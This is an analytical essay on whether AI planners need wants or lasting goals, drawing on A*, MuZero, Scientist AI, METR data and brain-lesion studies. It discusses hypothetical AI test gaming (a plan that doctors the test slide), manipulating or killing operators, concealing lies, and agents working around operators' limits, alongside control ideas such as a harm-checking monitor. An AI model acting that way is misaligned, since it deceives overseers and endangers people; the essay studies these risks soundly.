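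The companion, *The Road to Wanting*, also explains why training would produce such behaviour. It begins with a thermostat, which cannot learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater for ever. The next example is a wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches. When she came out, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. *The Road to Wanting* says that this wasp behaved as though she had an end in view, but allows that she may only have been following a slightly more general rule.

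In their last example, a driver who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" can make one journey, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan journeys between points they have never connected before. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution kept favouring changes of this kind because a world model combined with a search for good plans can handle more obstacles than a list of rules. Even a little planning helped, so wantlike behaviour could develop gradually. They expect AI training to reinforce the same mechanisms.

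This argument is better than the one from definitions because it offers a causal explanation that could be wrong. Training might, for instance, produce an ever larger collection of rules instead. The argument gives a reason to expect that training will produce world models and plan evaluation, but much less reason to expect lasting outcome goals in a system whose users choose its goals. Animals need goals of their own because nobody supplies them, whereas a taxi driver can use the street map to reach any address in town and gets a new destination from each passenger.

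Chapter 4 of the book, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, discusses the claim that a system's wants will differ from its training target. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described the expected result, which is that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs do not care about them and use the world's resources for their own ends. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* partly critiques this part of the book's argument and addresses the worry that AI systems' motives will be too alien to be safe.

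In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow disputes the earlier inference from impressive behaviour to wanting. He views computing in terms of the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads input, follows fixed instructions and produces output, and has no desires. Its behaviour can be too complex for anyone to understand, and Fortnow cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. But he warns against taking this complexity as a sign of agency. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he attributes that to its training.

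This objection doesn't address the definition, which requires only goal-directed behaviour. Fortnow is willing to grant that behaviour, and the definition applies even if training produced it. A chess program, for example, wins games even though it is following instructions. Readers of Fortnow's post raised a related difficulty by asking whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, then computation can evidently produce things that at least appear to have goals.

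Fortnow makes a stronger case when he objects to how the book's argument develops. As he reads it, chapter 3 argues that people can reason about an AI as though it had wants, but the later chapters treat a superintelligent AI as having preferences and acting in its own interest. Steering towards a target during a task is not the same as having interests that last beyond it. Christiano made much the same complaint about the 2023 essay.

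### Task length since 2023

When Soares wrote his essay, he could point to LLMs' poor performance at long tasks. They have since improved a great deal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months before the essay, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon.

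These figures are rough. METR's January table implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. Soares's argument faces two further problems. A model that fails half the time is far from being able to reach its target whatever obstacles arise. Also, METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a software job that takes a person two days may involve fewer surprises than an afternoon spent moving house.

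Even so, the growth is large enough to make the old predictions worth checking. Christiano had asked Soares to name a task that AI systems would not manage before they had wants, and predicted that Soares would still be writing such essays after AI had made research ten times faster. A commenter answered with a test that Soares had proposed in another context, which was to train a model only on text from before 1991 and see whether it could invent the indirect ways of specifying a superintelligent machine's goals that researchers have proposed since. That would be a good test of novel thinking, but passing it would not show that the model wanted anything, and Soares had noted that it tested the relevant ability only tangentially.

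Turner gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI system could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most of the apparent agency of AI systems to come from programs that prompted the models to plan, criticise and revise, rather than from the models themselves.

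Soares chose novels as an example, but they are an odd test of his argument because nothing outside the book interferes with the writing. Christiano pointed out that an author can produce foreshadowing by deciding what will happen, noting it and then adding the hints. The larger difficulty is that Turner did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. One commenter thought that a definition precise enough for predictions would require many more scientific insights. Turner replied that people who cannot say what wanting would look like have no basis for saying that GPT-4 lacks it.

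METR's horizons cannot settle this question, because they measure what systems achieve, not whether a target persists from one task to another. Cases in which long-running agents have worked around their operators' limits are more directly relevant. As an easy substitute for a definition, Turner suggested asking a number of alignment researchers to rate how much a given model seemed to want things. Repeating this survey over several years would give a trend to compare with METR's, though Christiano and Kokotajlo might well have rated the same model differently.

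## Can a planner be given its goal as an input and want nothing?

Route-finding software appears to plan without wanting anything. It works out a good route to whatever destination the user types in. A program that could design microscopes in the same way would be a counterexample to both the motivation claim and the outcome-goal claim.

Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example when he argued for tool AI, in a passage that Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and Karnofsky sees no reason for it to trick the user into taking that route. He says such software first calculates which action would do best by some measure. It then either shows the result to a person, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent. He considers it a category error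 to say that the tool version wants anything.

### Changing the destination of A*

A* is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a driver has to take a lens from a factory to the laboratory. One road from the factory leads to a mill 3 km away and another leads to a bridge 5 km away. In a straight line, the laboratory is 9 km from the mill and 4 km from the bridge. A* gives each place the score

f = g + h

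where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. With the straight-line distance as the estimate, the mill scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the bridge scores 5 + 4 = 9. The program therefore looks beyond the bridge first, where it finds a 5 km road to the laboratory, which makes 10 km in all. It can stop there without looking at any road beyond the mill, because no route through the mill can be shorter than 12 km.

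Now suppose the driver has to go to the airport, which is 2 km from the mill and 7 km from the bridge in a straight line. The mill scores 3 + 2 = 5 and the bridge scores 5 + 7 = 12. The program searches onward from the mill, finds a 3 km road to the airport and prints a route of 6 km. The code is unchanged, and the earlier search for a route to the laboratory has no effect on this one.

A* is therefore a counterexample to any claim that planning logically requires a lasting goal. Its plans can even be new in a modest sense, since it can find a route that nobody has ever driven. But its efficiency depends on h, and a person noticed that straight-line distance is a good guide on any map, whatever the destination. If the programmer sets every estimate to zero, A* still finds the shortest route, but it searches outwards in all directions. That is feasible on a road map but hopeless among the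 ten trillion plans of the 20-option example. Nobody has a formula for estimating how close an idea is to producing a sharper microscope.

### Planning as inference

Another way to plan is to treat the plan as something to infer. The program assumes that the goal has come about and asks which plan probably led to it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

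P(plan | success) ∝ P(plan) × P(success | plan)

The first factor on the right is the plan's prior weight, which measures how plausible the plan is before anyone considers the goal. In the microscope example, it could reflect how often engineers would try such a thing. The second factor is the chance that the plan would succeed, and it comes from the world model. Suppose that success means passing the laboratory's resolution test, and that there are three plans (the numbers are invented):

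| Plan | Prior weight | Chance of success | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the lenses | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 8% |
| Improve the detector | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 23% |
| Shrink the laser | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 69% |

The products add up to 0.087, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The plan that engineers would try least often has by far the highest value there. If the director asks for a telescope instead, the program needs new success chances from the world model, and perhaps new priors, but it doesn't have to discard an old goal.

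A commenter called Eli sketched a planning oracle that takes its goal from a user's typed request, such as curing cancer without harming the biosphere or spending too much money. One part of the system interprets the request using a model of people, another generates plans conditional on the requested outcome, and a display shows the user the plans and what they would lead to.

The table doesn't show where the three plans came from. Without a list of plans, a program could draw them at random according to their prior weights and keep those that succeed in the world model. With these numbers, it would need about 12 draws on average to find a success. But a plan that engineers would almost never think of could take as long to find as it would by blind search, unless the program learned which half-finished plans deserve more attention. Byrnes thinks motivation becomes necessary at this point.

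### Why MuZero is harder to redirect

DeepMind's MuZero learned which sequences of moves to explore when planning. It plays games by imagining possible sequences, and for each imagined position a neural network predicts the reward, the value and the most promising moves. The program uses these predictions to choose which sequences to extend. MuZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

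MuZero does not take its goal as a separate input. Suppose someone asks a chess-trained MuZero to lose on purpose, by forcing its opponent to checkmate it. Reversing the sign of every value would not be enough, because the values estimate who will win when both players are trying to win. In a position they rate as hopeless for MuZero, an opponent who is trying not to win can often avoid winning easily. MuZero would need retraining to learn which positions are good in the new game. Its world model might need retraining too, because it learned to keep the information that helps predict rewards, values and moves, and a new goal may depend on other information.

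MuZero therefore has something close to a motivation to plan well, but only for one goal, whereas the A* programmer's formula gives sensible estimates for any destination. Researchers have combined learned guidance with a replaceable goal by training value functions that take the goal as an extra input. For example, a robot arm trained with many target positions can learn which movements are promising for a new target. Such a system has learned to favour some steps over others, but which steps it favours depends on the goal it is given.

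This combination fits the motivation claim and contradicts the outcome-goal claim, at least for simple tasks. Whether it would extend to designing microscopes depends on how much a system would learn from practising with other goals. Arm positions vary smoothly, so reaching one is good practice for reaching nearby ones. It is less obvious that designing a hundred telescopes and cameras would teach a system to recognise the value of a smaller laser.

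### Is ranking plans already a way of wanting?

Someone who thinks planning requires motivation could argue that these programs do want something, since each favours some results over others. Byrnes partly supports this view in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He counts model-based planning algorithms as consequentialist, along with RL agents, because people design both to find actions that maximise an objective by any means available. He says anyone who built such systems in the 2010s can confirm that they are ruthless by default when they work at all. In his example, such an algorithm turns the objective "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

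The observation about ruthlessness applies even to A*. If the map contains only distances, the program will route a lorry through a school playground to save ten metres. The program's lack of feelings or lasting goals doesn't make the route safer.

But calling this wanting reduces the motivation claim to the evaluation claim and makes the word useless for prediction. When people learn that a driver wants to reach the laboratory, they expect her to try again tomorrow if the road is closed and to object if someone changes the destination. Neither expectation is reasonable for A*. A machine that wants things is alarming because of predictions like these, and a definition broad enough to include A* doesn't support them. Karnofsky made the related observation that one could fit a utility function (a numerical scale of preferences) to any set of actions.

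*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness more narrowly. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, and needs a persistent state to keep track of that preference. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, but a classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data is not. The classifier would acquire a preference if its trainers gave one class twice the weight of another. By this definition, A* is goal-directed for at most the fraction of a second that a search takes.

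### Would a planner with more freedom do better?

Gwern accepts that people can build tools of Karnofsky's kind but argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform them. His first reason is economic. People want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. Human checking also limits speed. If it takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of that process.

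Gwern's second reason bears more directly on planning. He thinks that being able to choose actions makes a system better at thinking, because many useful actions take place inside the computer. A system can choose which parts of its input to examine closely, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from and what experiment to request next. He argues that reinforcement learning can improve all these choices, and that a system that makes them well will outperform one that processes a fixed set of data in a fixed way.

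Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the engineers want to find the laser power at which a sample starts to burn, to within one milliwatt, and they know it lies between 0 and 100 milliwatts. Testing powers at random would probably take more than a hundred shots, while starting at 50 and halving the remaining range each time takes seven. Gwern cites a theoretical result of the same form, in which choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

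He also gives the example of a robot arm that has to grip an object. A data set of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system trained only on that data could not learn to grip. An agent can try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, in positions that no human game had reached.

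Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. When acting wouldn't help, the agent can refrain and behave as a tool would. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain. The proof compares the best performance each kind of system could reach, and doesn't show that the agent needs a goal that lasts beyond the task.

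The halving procedure in the laser experiment illustrates the gap. It chooses its own data, basing each choice on the last result, but after the seventh shot nothing in it tends towards taking an eighth. Bengio and colleagues propose to give their own system a similar freedom. It could spend a variable amount of time on each question, generating explanations and arguments that reduce its uncertainty about the answer, without carrying a state over to the next question. They also use Go as an example, but to support the opposite conclusion. AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely inside a computer, using known rules, so they treat it as a case of making training data from a world model.

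Gwern's argument is therefore weaker where a good world model exists and stronger where the model lacks facts that only an experiment can supply. A tool can still suggest the experiment for people to run, but it then has to wait for them, so his economic argument applies again.

The skill of choosing well has to last from one question to the next. A system that has learned to check power budgets early will keep that habit whatever instrument it designs next. Gwern's argument therefore gives some support to the motivation claim, but a system with such habits can still take a new goal from every user.

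### Does the danger come from the planner or the plan?

Even a planner that wants nothing might be dangerous. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in September 2021, in an online conversation that Soares moderated. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, proposed a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. People could give it a situation other than their own, and it would output a plan that would work for someone in that situation. Ngo thought that producing such a plan differed from what an agent does when it tries to achieve goals in its actual situation.

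In an Astral Codex Ten post about the conversation, Scott Alexander compares asking such a system how to defeat Voldemort with asking it how to end world hunger. The system would treat both as exercises in connecting premises to conclusions.

Yudkowsky agreed that Ngo's design was coherent and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he pointed out that if people gave the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would search for ways to change the real world, even though its internal drives were the same. He described the planner as "one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind of system, meaning that a programmer could connect its output to something that carried out the plans. He also doubted that having a person carry out the plans would offer much protection. He argued that if a superintelligence designs a strand of DNA for a nanomachine, the result is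 the same whether the superintelligence sends the design to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an e-mail.

Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the work of finding outputs that achieve a goal. He imagines a time machine that has no mind but happens to produce whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If outputs that kill its operators would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a sufficiently strong search will find such outputs. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) reports a conversation in which someone called John similarly argues that people wrongly locate the problem in the AI that makes the decisions, when it comes from the difficulty of the search.

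We can illustrate this by adding a fourth plan to the three microscope plans, which is to doctor the test slide so that any microscope would pass. Engineers would hardly ever do this, so its prior weight is only 0.001, but it always works. Its product is therefore also 0.001, about 1% of the total. If the director then makes the test so demanding that each honest plan is only a hundredth as likely to succeed, the honest products add up to 0.00087, and the doctored slide's share rises to about 53%. The share rises because the program was asked for a plan that passes the test and the honest plans now pass less often, not because the program wishes to deceive anyone.

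Yudkowsky is right that taking away a planner's wants does not make its plans safe, but doing so does remove one source of danger. A planner with no stake in whether people adopt its plan has no reason to slant its answer when they ask a further question, such as what an inspector would object to. A planner that wanted the laboratory to use the doctored slide would have such a reason. The safeguard still depends on asking the right question. Gwern cites a warning from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, that a tool's summary might leave out the drawback people would care about most.

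Ngo next asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system capable of designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completed such a thought. He also doubted that training would separate the two kinds of thinking. An AI that has only driven red cars can probably drive blue ones, because the skill is nearly the same, and he thought planning around physical obstacles might extend to planning around people just as easily.

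Ngo proposed estimating the risk by comparing the extra reward a system would get in training from modelling people with the extra reward from becoming a better engineer. Yudkowsky objected that abilities can appear without being directly rewarded. Evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, not for building nuclear reactors, but the brains that resulted could build reactors too.

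The microscope planner gets no reward for modelling the engineers if an optics simulator supplies its reward, but modelling them may be the easiest way to improve if the reward comes from their approval. The handaxe example shows that using a simulator does not guarantee that the planner's abilities will stay narrow, although it provides little evidence about how often a narrow training task would produce such a broad ability. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that people could build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not agentic. He thought science was more dangerous because it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments. He also thought that very little was "universally necessary" across all possible designs, so his argument concerns what present methods are likely to produce first.

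Alexander illustrates how a planner might become an agent by imagining a perfectly accurate text predictor. To continue a story about a malevolent superintelligent agent, the predictor would need an accurate model of that agent. It would then need only a connection from that model to an output device to act as the agent. Alexander finds this less alarming than many other cases because the predictor is not trying to make the connection. As he understands it, Yudkowsky fears that training could create the connection by accident, if behaving like the agent earned more reward.

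### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, leads an attempt to design a powerful system without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues call it Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories. The laboratory might ask how likely a microscope with a laser a tenth of the usual size would be to pass the resolution test, and Scientist AI's estimate would go in the chance-of-success column of the table of plans.

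Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They want to keep intelligence, restrict the ability to affect the world, and eliminate goal-directedness. Training changes only their proposed system's internal parameters to fit a fixed objective, so it never rewards the system for altering anything outside the computer. Each properly posed question has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. If training succeeds completely, the system therefore cannot choose an answer for the effect it will have.

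Real training would only approximate that ideal, and even honest predictions can influence events. A published election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its answers would get closer to the correct ones.

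The main objection is that people will want Scientist AI to tell them what to do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by asking what action would achieve a goal, carrying it out, feeding in the results and asking again. They also accept that even a single request for a plan could bring back some of the risk. Picking plans with a high probability of success might resemble maximising a reward, and a goal hard to reach safely might lead to a plan that exploits a loophole in the safety rules, much like the doctored slide. As a defence, they propose a second copy of the system that estimates each answer's probability of harm and blocks the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. This copy would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards, and someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

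Novelty is a separate difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. An explorer can guess where the next peak might be from those already found, but has no guarantee of finding them all. The researchers would start with theories human scientists have already proposed, so the system doesn't overlook them, but this does not supply new ones.

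Scientist AI's creators suggest generating new theories by building on generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates in proportion to a score. Here the score would measure how probable a theory is, and the network would build each theory step by step. A network that did this well would have learned which partial theories are worth extending. That looks a lot like a learned disposition to favour some thoughts over others, even though the creators describe the system as having no goals. A successful Scientist AI would therefore be strong evidence against the outcome-goal claim, but it might well support the motivation claim.

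The 2025 paper had evidence for only parts of the design. Researchers had used generative flow networks to find causal theories in particular domains, where the theories were short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. Bengio and colleagues said that no one had yet shown how the methods could scale further. For nearer-term use, they planned to start with an existing leading model, which had learned mostly by imitating human text, and adapt it to propose explanations and estimate risks.

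## What do human and animal brains show?

Byrnes relies on brains more than on any other learned planner, but having both motives and plans does not show that brains need the motives in order to plan. A direct test would remove the motivation and see what planning remained. Nobody can do that without affecting anything else, but psychologists have withheld rewards from animals, and strokes, tumours and poisonings have left some people with very little drive and most of their intellect.

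### Rats that learned a maze without food

In an experiment published in 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze once a day. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* notes that all the rats were hungry. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found none until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had received food every day. Ormrod (2008) adds that it surpassed them. The rats had evidently learned the maze during the days without food but had made little use of that knowledge. Psychologists call this latent learning.

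The speed of the change is hard to explain with the simple temporal-difference rule behind the cake example. Under that rule, the first rewarded run raises the value of only the last junction before the food, and the second run raises the value of the junction before that. In a maze with ten junctions, the first junction would gain no value until the tenth run. Some versions of the rule update a whole path at once, but they still need a rewarded run along a good path. A simpler explanation is that the rats already had a map, learned on day 11 that the end was worth reaching, and used the map to get there. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, defines planning in this way, as simulating the outcomes of future decisions in a model of the environment. A planner of this kind can change its first step as soon as an outcome becomes more valuable.

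The experiment therefore separates having a world model from using it. It fits Byrnes's view that prediction doesn't require reward, but it doesn't separate planning from motivation, because the rats showed what they knew only once there was something they wanted at the end. The rats may also have had a motive to learn. Ormrod points out that they improved somewhat before they had received any food, perhaps because they were curious or wanted to get out. The experiment also required little novelty, since the rats had ten days to explore the corridors they later ran through quickly.

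### People who do nothing until someone asks

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strokes, stopped and sank to the bottom. He realised that he was drowning and could still work out that a few strong kicks would bring him to the surface, but he didn't kick until he saw his daughter coming to save him. Doctors found two large tumours in his brain. One was pressing on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to start movements and thoughts.

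Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes it as a failure to activate mental processes spontaneously, which outside stimulation can completely reverse. Patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. In an earlier paper, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities.

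One of the patients Laplane and Dubois discuss, a businessman, was inert when left alone but played bridge at a high level when someone stimulated him. This is better evidence of planning than a good score on a memory test, because a bridge player almost never sees the same hand twice and has to think several tricks ahead. The plans are new in the sense that A*'s routes can be new, although the rules are fixed and an experienced player knows many standard manoeuvres. Nobody has reported such a patient inventing anything comparable to the microscope.

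A defender of the motivation claim could answer that the other person supplies the missing motivation. This is clearly true in one sense, since an invitation to play gives the businessman an end, much as a user gives A* a destination. But he can't learn from the invitation which card to play or which lines of play are worth considering. Something in his brain must still favour useful thoughts over useless ones, and it may well be the learned disposition that Byrnes describes. The case counts against the outcome-goal claim, at least if outcome goals have to last longer than a game, but is compatible with the motivation claim.

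Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tested how these patients respond to prompts. They asked 13 people with auto-activation deficit and 13 with Parkinson's disease to squeeze a hand grip. When told how hard to squeeze, the two groups did equally well. In another task, participants could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. Compared with the Parkinson's group, the patients with auto-activation deficit had normal skin responses to the money, which suggests that they registered how much was at stake, but they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones. They could apparently act on an instruction without relying on the broken link between reward and effort. If the same is true of bridge, the invitation bypasses the patient's ordinary motivation and does not repair it, but squeezing a grip is very different from choosing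 a line of play.

Scientific American reports that patients pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) adds that stimulation sometimes fails altogether. Someone who needs encouragement every few minutes may be able to carry out each step of a plan but could not design a microscope on their own.

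### What the prompt leaves out

Habib followed a 60-year-old university professor for more than seven years after small strokes had damaged the basal ganglia on both sides of his brain. The professor would sit facing his neurologist in silence until the first question, which he usually answered briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

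The professor's memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. In this test, a person has to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards (by colour, for example) when the examiner says only whether each attempt is right or wrong. He hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, was moderately impaired on the same test. Of the tests in these reports, this one comes closest to the fourth step of Byrnes's argument, because success depends on trying out ideas and learning which work. The pattern suggests that a prompt can bring out knowledge and familiar skills more easily than it can replace a person's own search for an answer.

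The case of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, complicates that reading. He had fallen into a coma after a heroin overdose and woke with a complete loss of initiative. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues tested him over three years (*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, 2019). In one test, they asked him to sort a set of cards in as many ways as he could find, then to name the rules behind the examiner's sorts, and finally to sort the cards from clues.

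| Measure | Healthy adults | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sorts he found himself | about 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Rules he named correctly | about 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct sorts with explicit clues | about 23 | 24 | 24 |

LD did as well as healthy people when he had explicit clues, but those clues supplied much of the idea as well as a reason to act. Between the two dates, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. On his own initiative, he went shopping and chose films. But he was still very poor at naming rules and depended on others to plan and carry out complicated activities.

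LD's planning did not recover along with the drive, so lack of drive was probably not the main cause of the poor planning. Riveros and colleagues conclude that motivation and cognition depend on partly separate circuits. Habib describes the reverse pattern in a salesman whose strokes had damaged the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. His memory and abstract reasoning recovered within a year, but he remained inert and reported no spontaneous thoughts.

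These cases suggest that general drive is neither sufficient for good planning nor necessary for reasoning on demand. But neither patient cleanly tests the motivation claim, which concerns a tendency to favour productive thoughts. That tendency is different from the drive to start physical actions, such as getting out of a chair, and the researchers did not measure it separately. LD had also lost some planning ability to brain damage, and motivation might not have been able to make up for that loss.

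A brain can also produce thoughts when it seems unable to start them deliberately. Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke patients with auto-activation deficit from REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. Some reported dreams, even though their minds were blank by day (Medical Xpress, *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank*, 2013). So thoughts can follow one another without the patients' usual daytime prompts. But dreams seldom solve problems, and the claim that novel planning requires motivation is about finding thoughts that solve them.

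### Good solutions and bad decisions

The patient EVR started things readily but made poor decisions. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, call him probably the best-documented case of changed behaviour after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. He was successful in his profession before he developed a tumour there, but managed his own life badly afterwards. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review cases of damage to this region and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and note that standard tests found little or no intellectual deficit that could explain such patients' very poor judgment.

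In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio published a study of whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to handle social situations. In one of their tests, the means-ends problem-solving procedure, a person is given the beginning and end of a story and has to fill in the middle. In a typical item, someone moves to a new neighbourhood knowing nobody and ends up with good friends. Scorers look for effective steps from the beginning to the end. EVR produced good solutions, so he could still reason from an end to the means.

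This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. EVR could say how a character might make friends without wanting that character to have any. However, knowledge of ordinary social life helps on the test, and most adults have seen people make friends, so a competent answer is probably a small variation on something familiar and would not count as a novel plan. The test also gives people the goal and doesn't require them to choose between solutions or act on one.

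Soares could even cite EVR in support of his view. EVR had the means-end reasoning to answer questions about short stories, but he could not manage his own affairs, which requires a long series of decisions and corrections. If success at long projects depends on steering steadily towards outcomes, EVR may have failed because his ability to do this was impaired. On this reading, he could still answer the test questions because they required him only to describe a plan, not to stick to one.

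Blair and Cipolotti describe an experiment that tests the missing ability more directly. Players draw cards from several packs. Some packs pay high rewards but lose money overall, while others pay less but make money overall. Healthy people learned to choose the profitable packs, and their skin began to react before they drew from a losing one. Patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing from the losing packs. Damasio proposes that emotional reactions in the body normally mark options as good or bad, which is similar to the marking of thoughts in Byrnes's account. On this view, EVR could evaluate an option when someone asked him about it, but experience did not properly shape which options attracted him.

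Some patients with ventromedial damage may instead make bad social decisions because they misread other people, which would be a failure of the world model and not of motivation. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 with damage higher up on the side of the frontal lobe, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. EVR's good answers make a general loss of social knowledge less likely in his case, but they don't show that he could read faces, because the stories were written.

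### The price of thinking hard

Healthy people also prefer to avoid hard thinking. *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults* reviews experiments in which people preferred tasks with less switching between rules. They also tended to prefer tasks that required them to remember less, even when the harder tasks paid more. *The role of cognitive effort in subjective reward devaluation and risky decision-making* found that people would rather take a safe option than risk having to make a large mental effort.

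Dopamine, a chemical messenger on which the basal ganglia depend, appears to influence these choices. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply it. Patients off their medication give up rewards to avoid squeezing a hand grip, but on medication they choose the harder option as often as healthy people do. According to the review *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, the medication also makes patients less likely to avoid demanding mental tasks, even without an explicit reward. *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults*, however, describes the role of dopamine and related chemicals as less clear for mental effort than for physical effort.

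A simple model shows what dopamine might be changing. Suppose a person accepts a task when

w × R − C > 0

where R is the expected reward, C is how costly the effort feels, and w is how strongly the prospect of reward counts. With R = 5, C = 6 and w = 1, the result is −1 and the person declines. Raising w to 1.5 gives 1.5, so the person accepts. Lowering C to 4 would also lead to acceptance. Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, argue that dopamine mainly tracks future reward and is less sensitive to the expected cost of effort, which would make w the more likely target.

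In this model, willingness can change while skill stays the same, but real brains may not keep the two so separate. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* also cites brain scans in which people who released more dopamine during demanding tasks performed better, though this correlation doesn't show that the dopamine caused the better performance. Treatment results are mixed. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient with profound apathy whose insensitivity to reward went away with treatment. LD, however, took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, without any visible change.

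These experiments support the first step of Byrnes's argument, that thinking involves choices, but only at a coarse scale. They measure whether people take on a whole task, and don't show that each thought is selected for its benefits and drawbacks once the task has begun. Remembering a list or switching between rules also requires little novel planning. Some finer-scale evidence comes from a study that sampled people's thoughts during a dull task. The minds of patients with ventromedial damage wandered less than other people's, which suggests that a region involved in valuing options also affects which thoughts arise.

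### From brains to other learned systems

All the patients who planned well had learned to do so before they fell ill. The businessman could have acquired his bridge skills through years of wanting to win, and EVR had a successful career before his illness. Their cases show what a brain can still do after its motivation is damaged, but the motivation claim is also about how the ability to plan develops. Switching off a machine's reward after training would be the equivalent test, and it would give little evidence about what the machine could have learned without reward.

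Injuries in infancy are therefore more relevant. Researchers examined two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before 16 months of age. Both had normal basic intellectual abilities but behaved badly in social life, as patients injured later do. They also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, which patients injured later do not. This fits the idea that people need normal emotional reactions to learn such reasoning, even if adults can use it without them. But there were only two cases, and the early damage may also have disrupted learning in ways unrelated to motivation.

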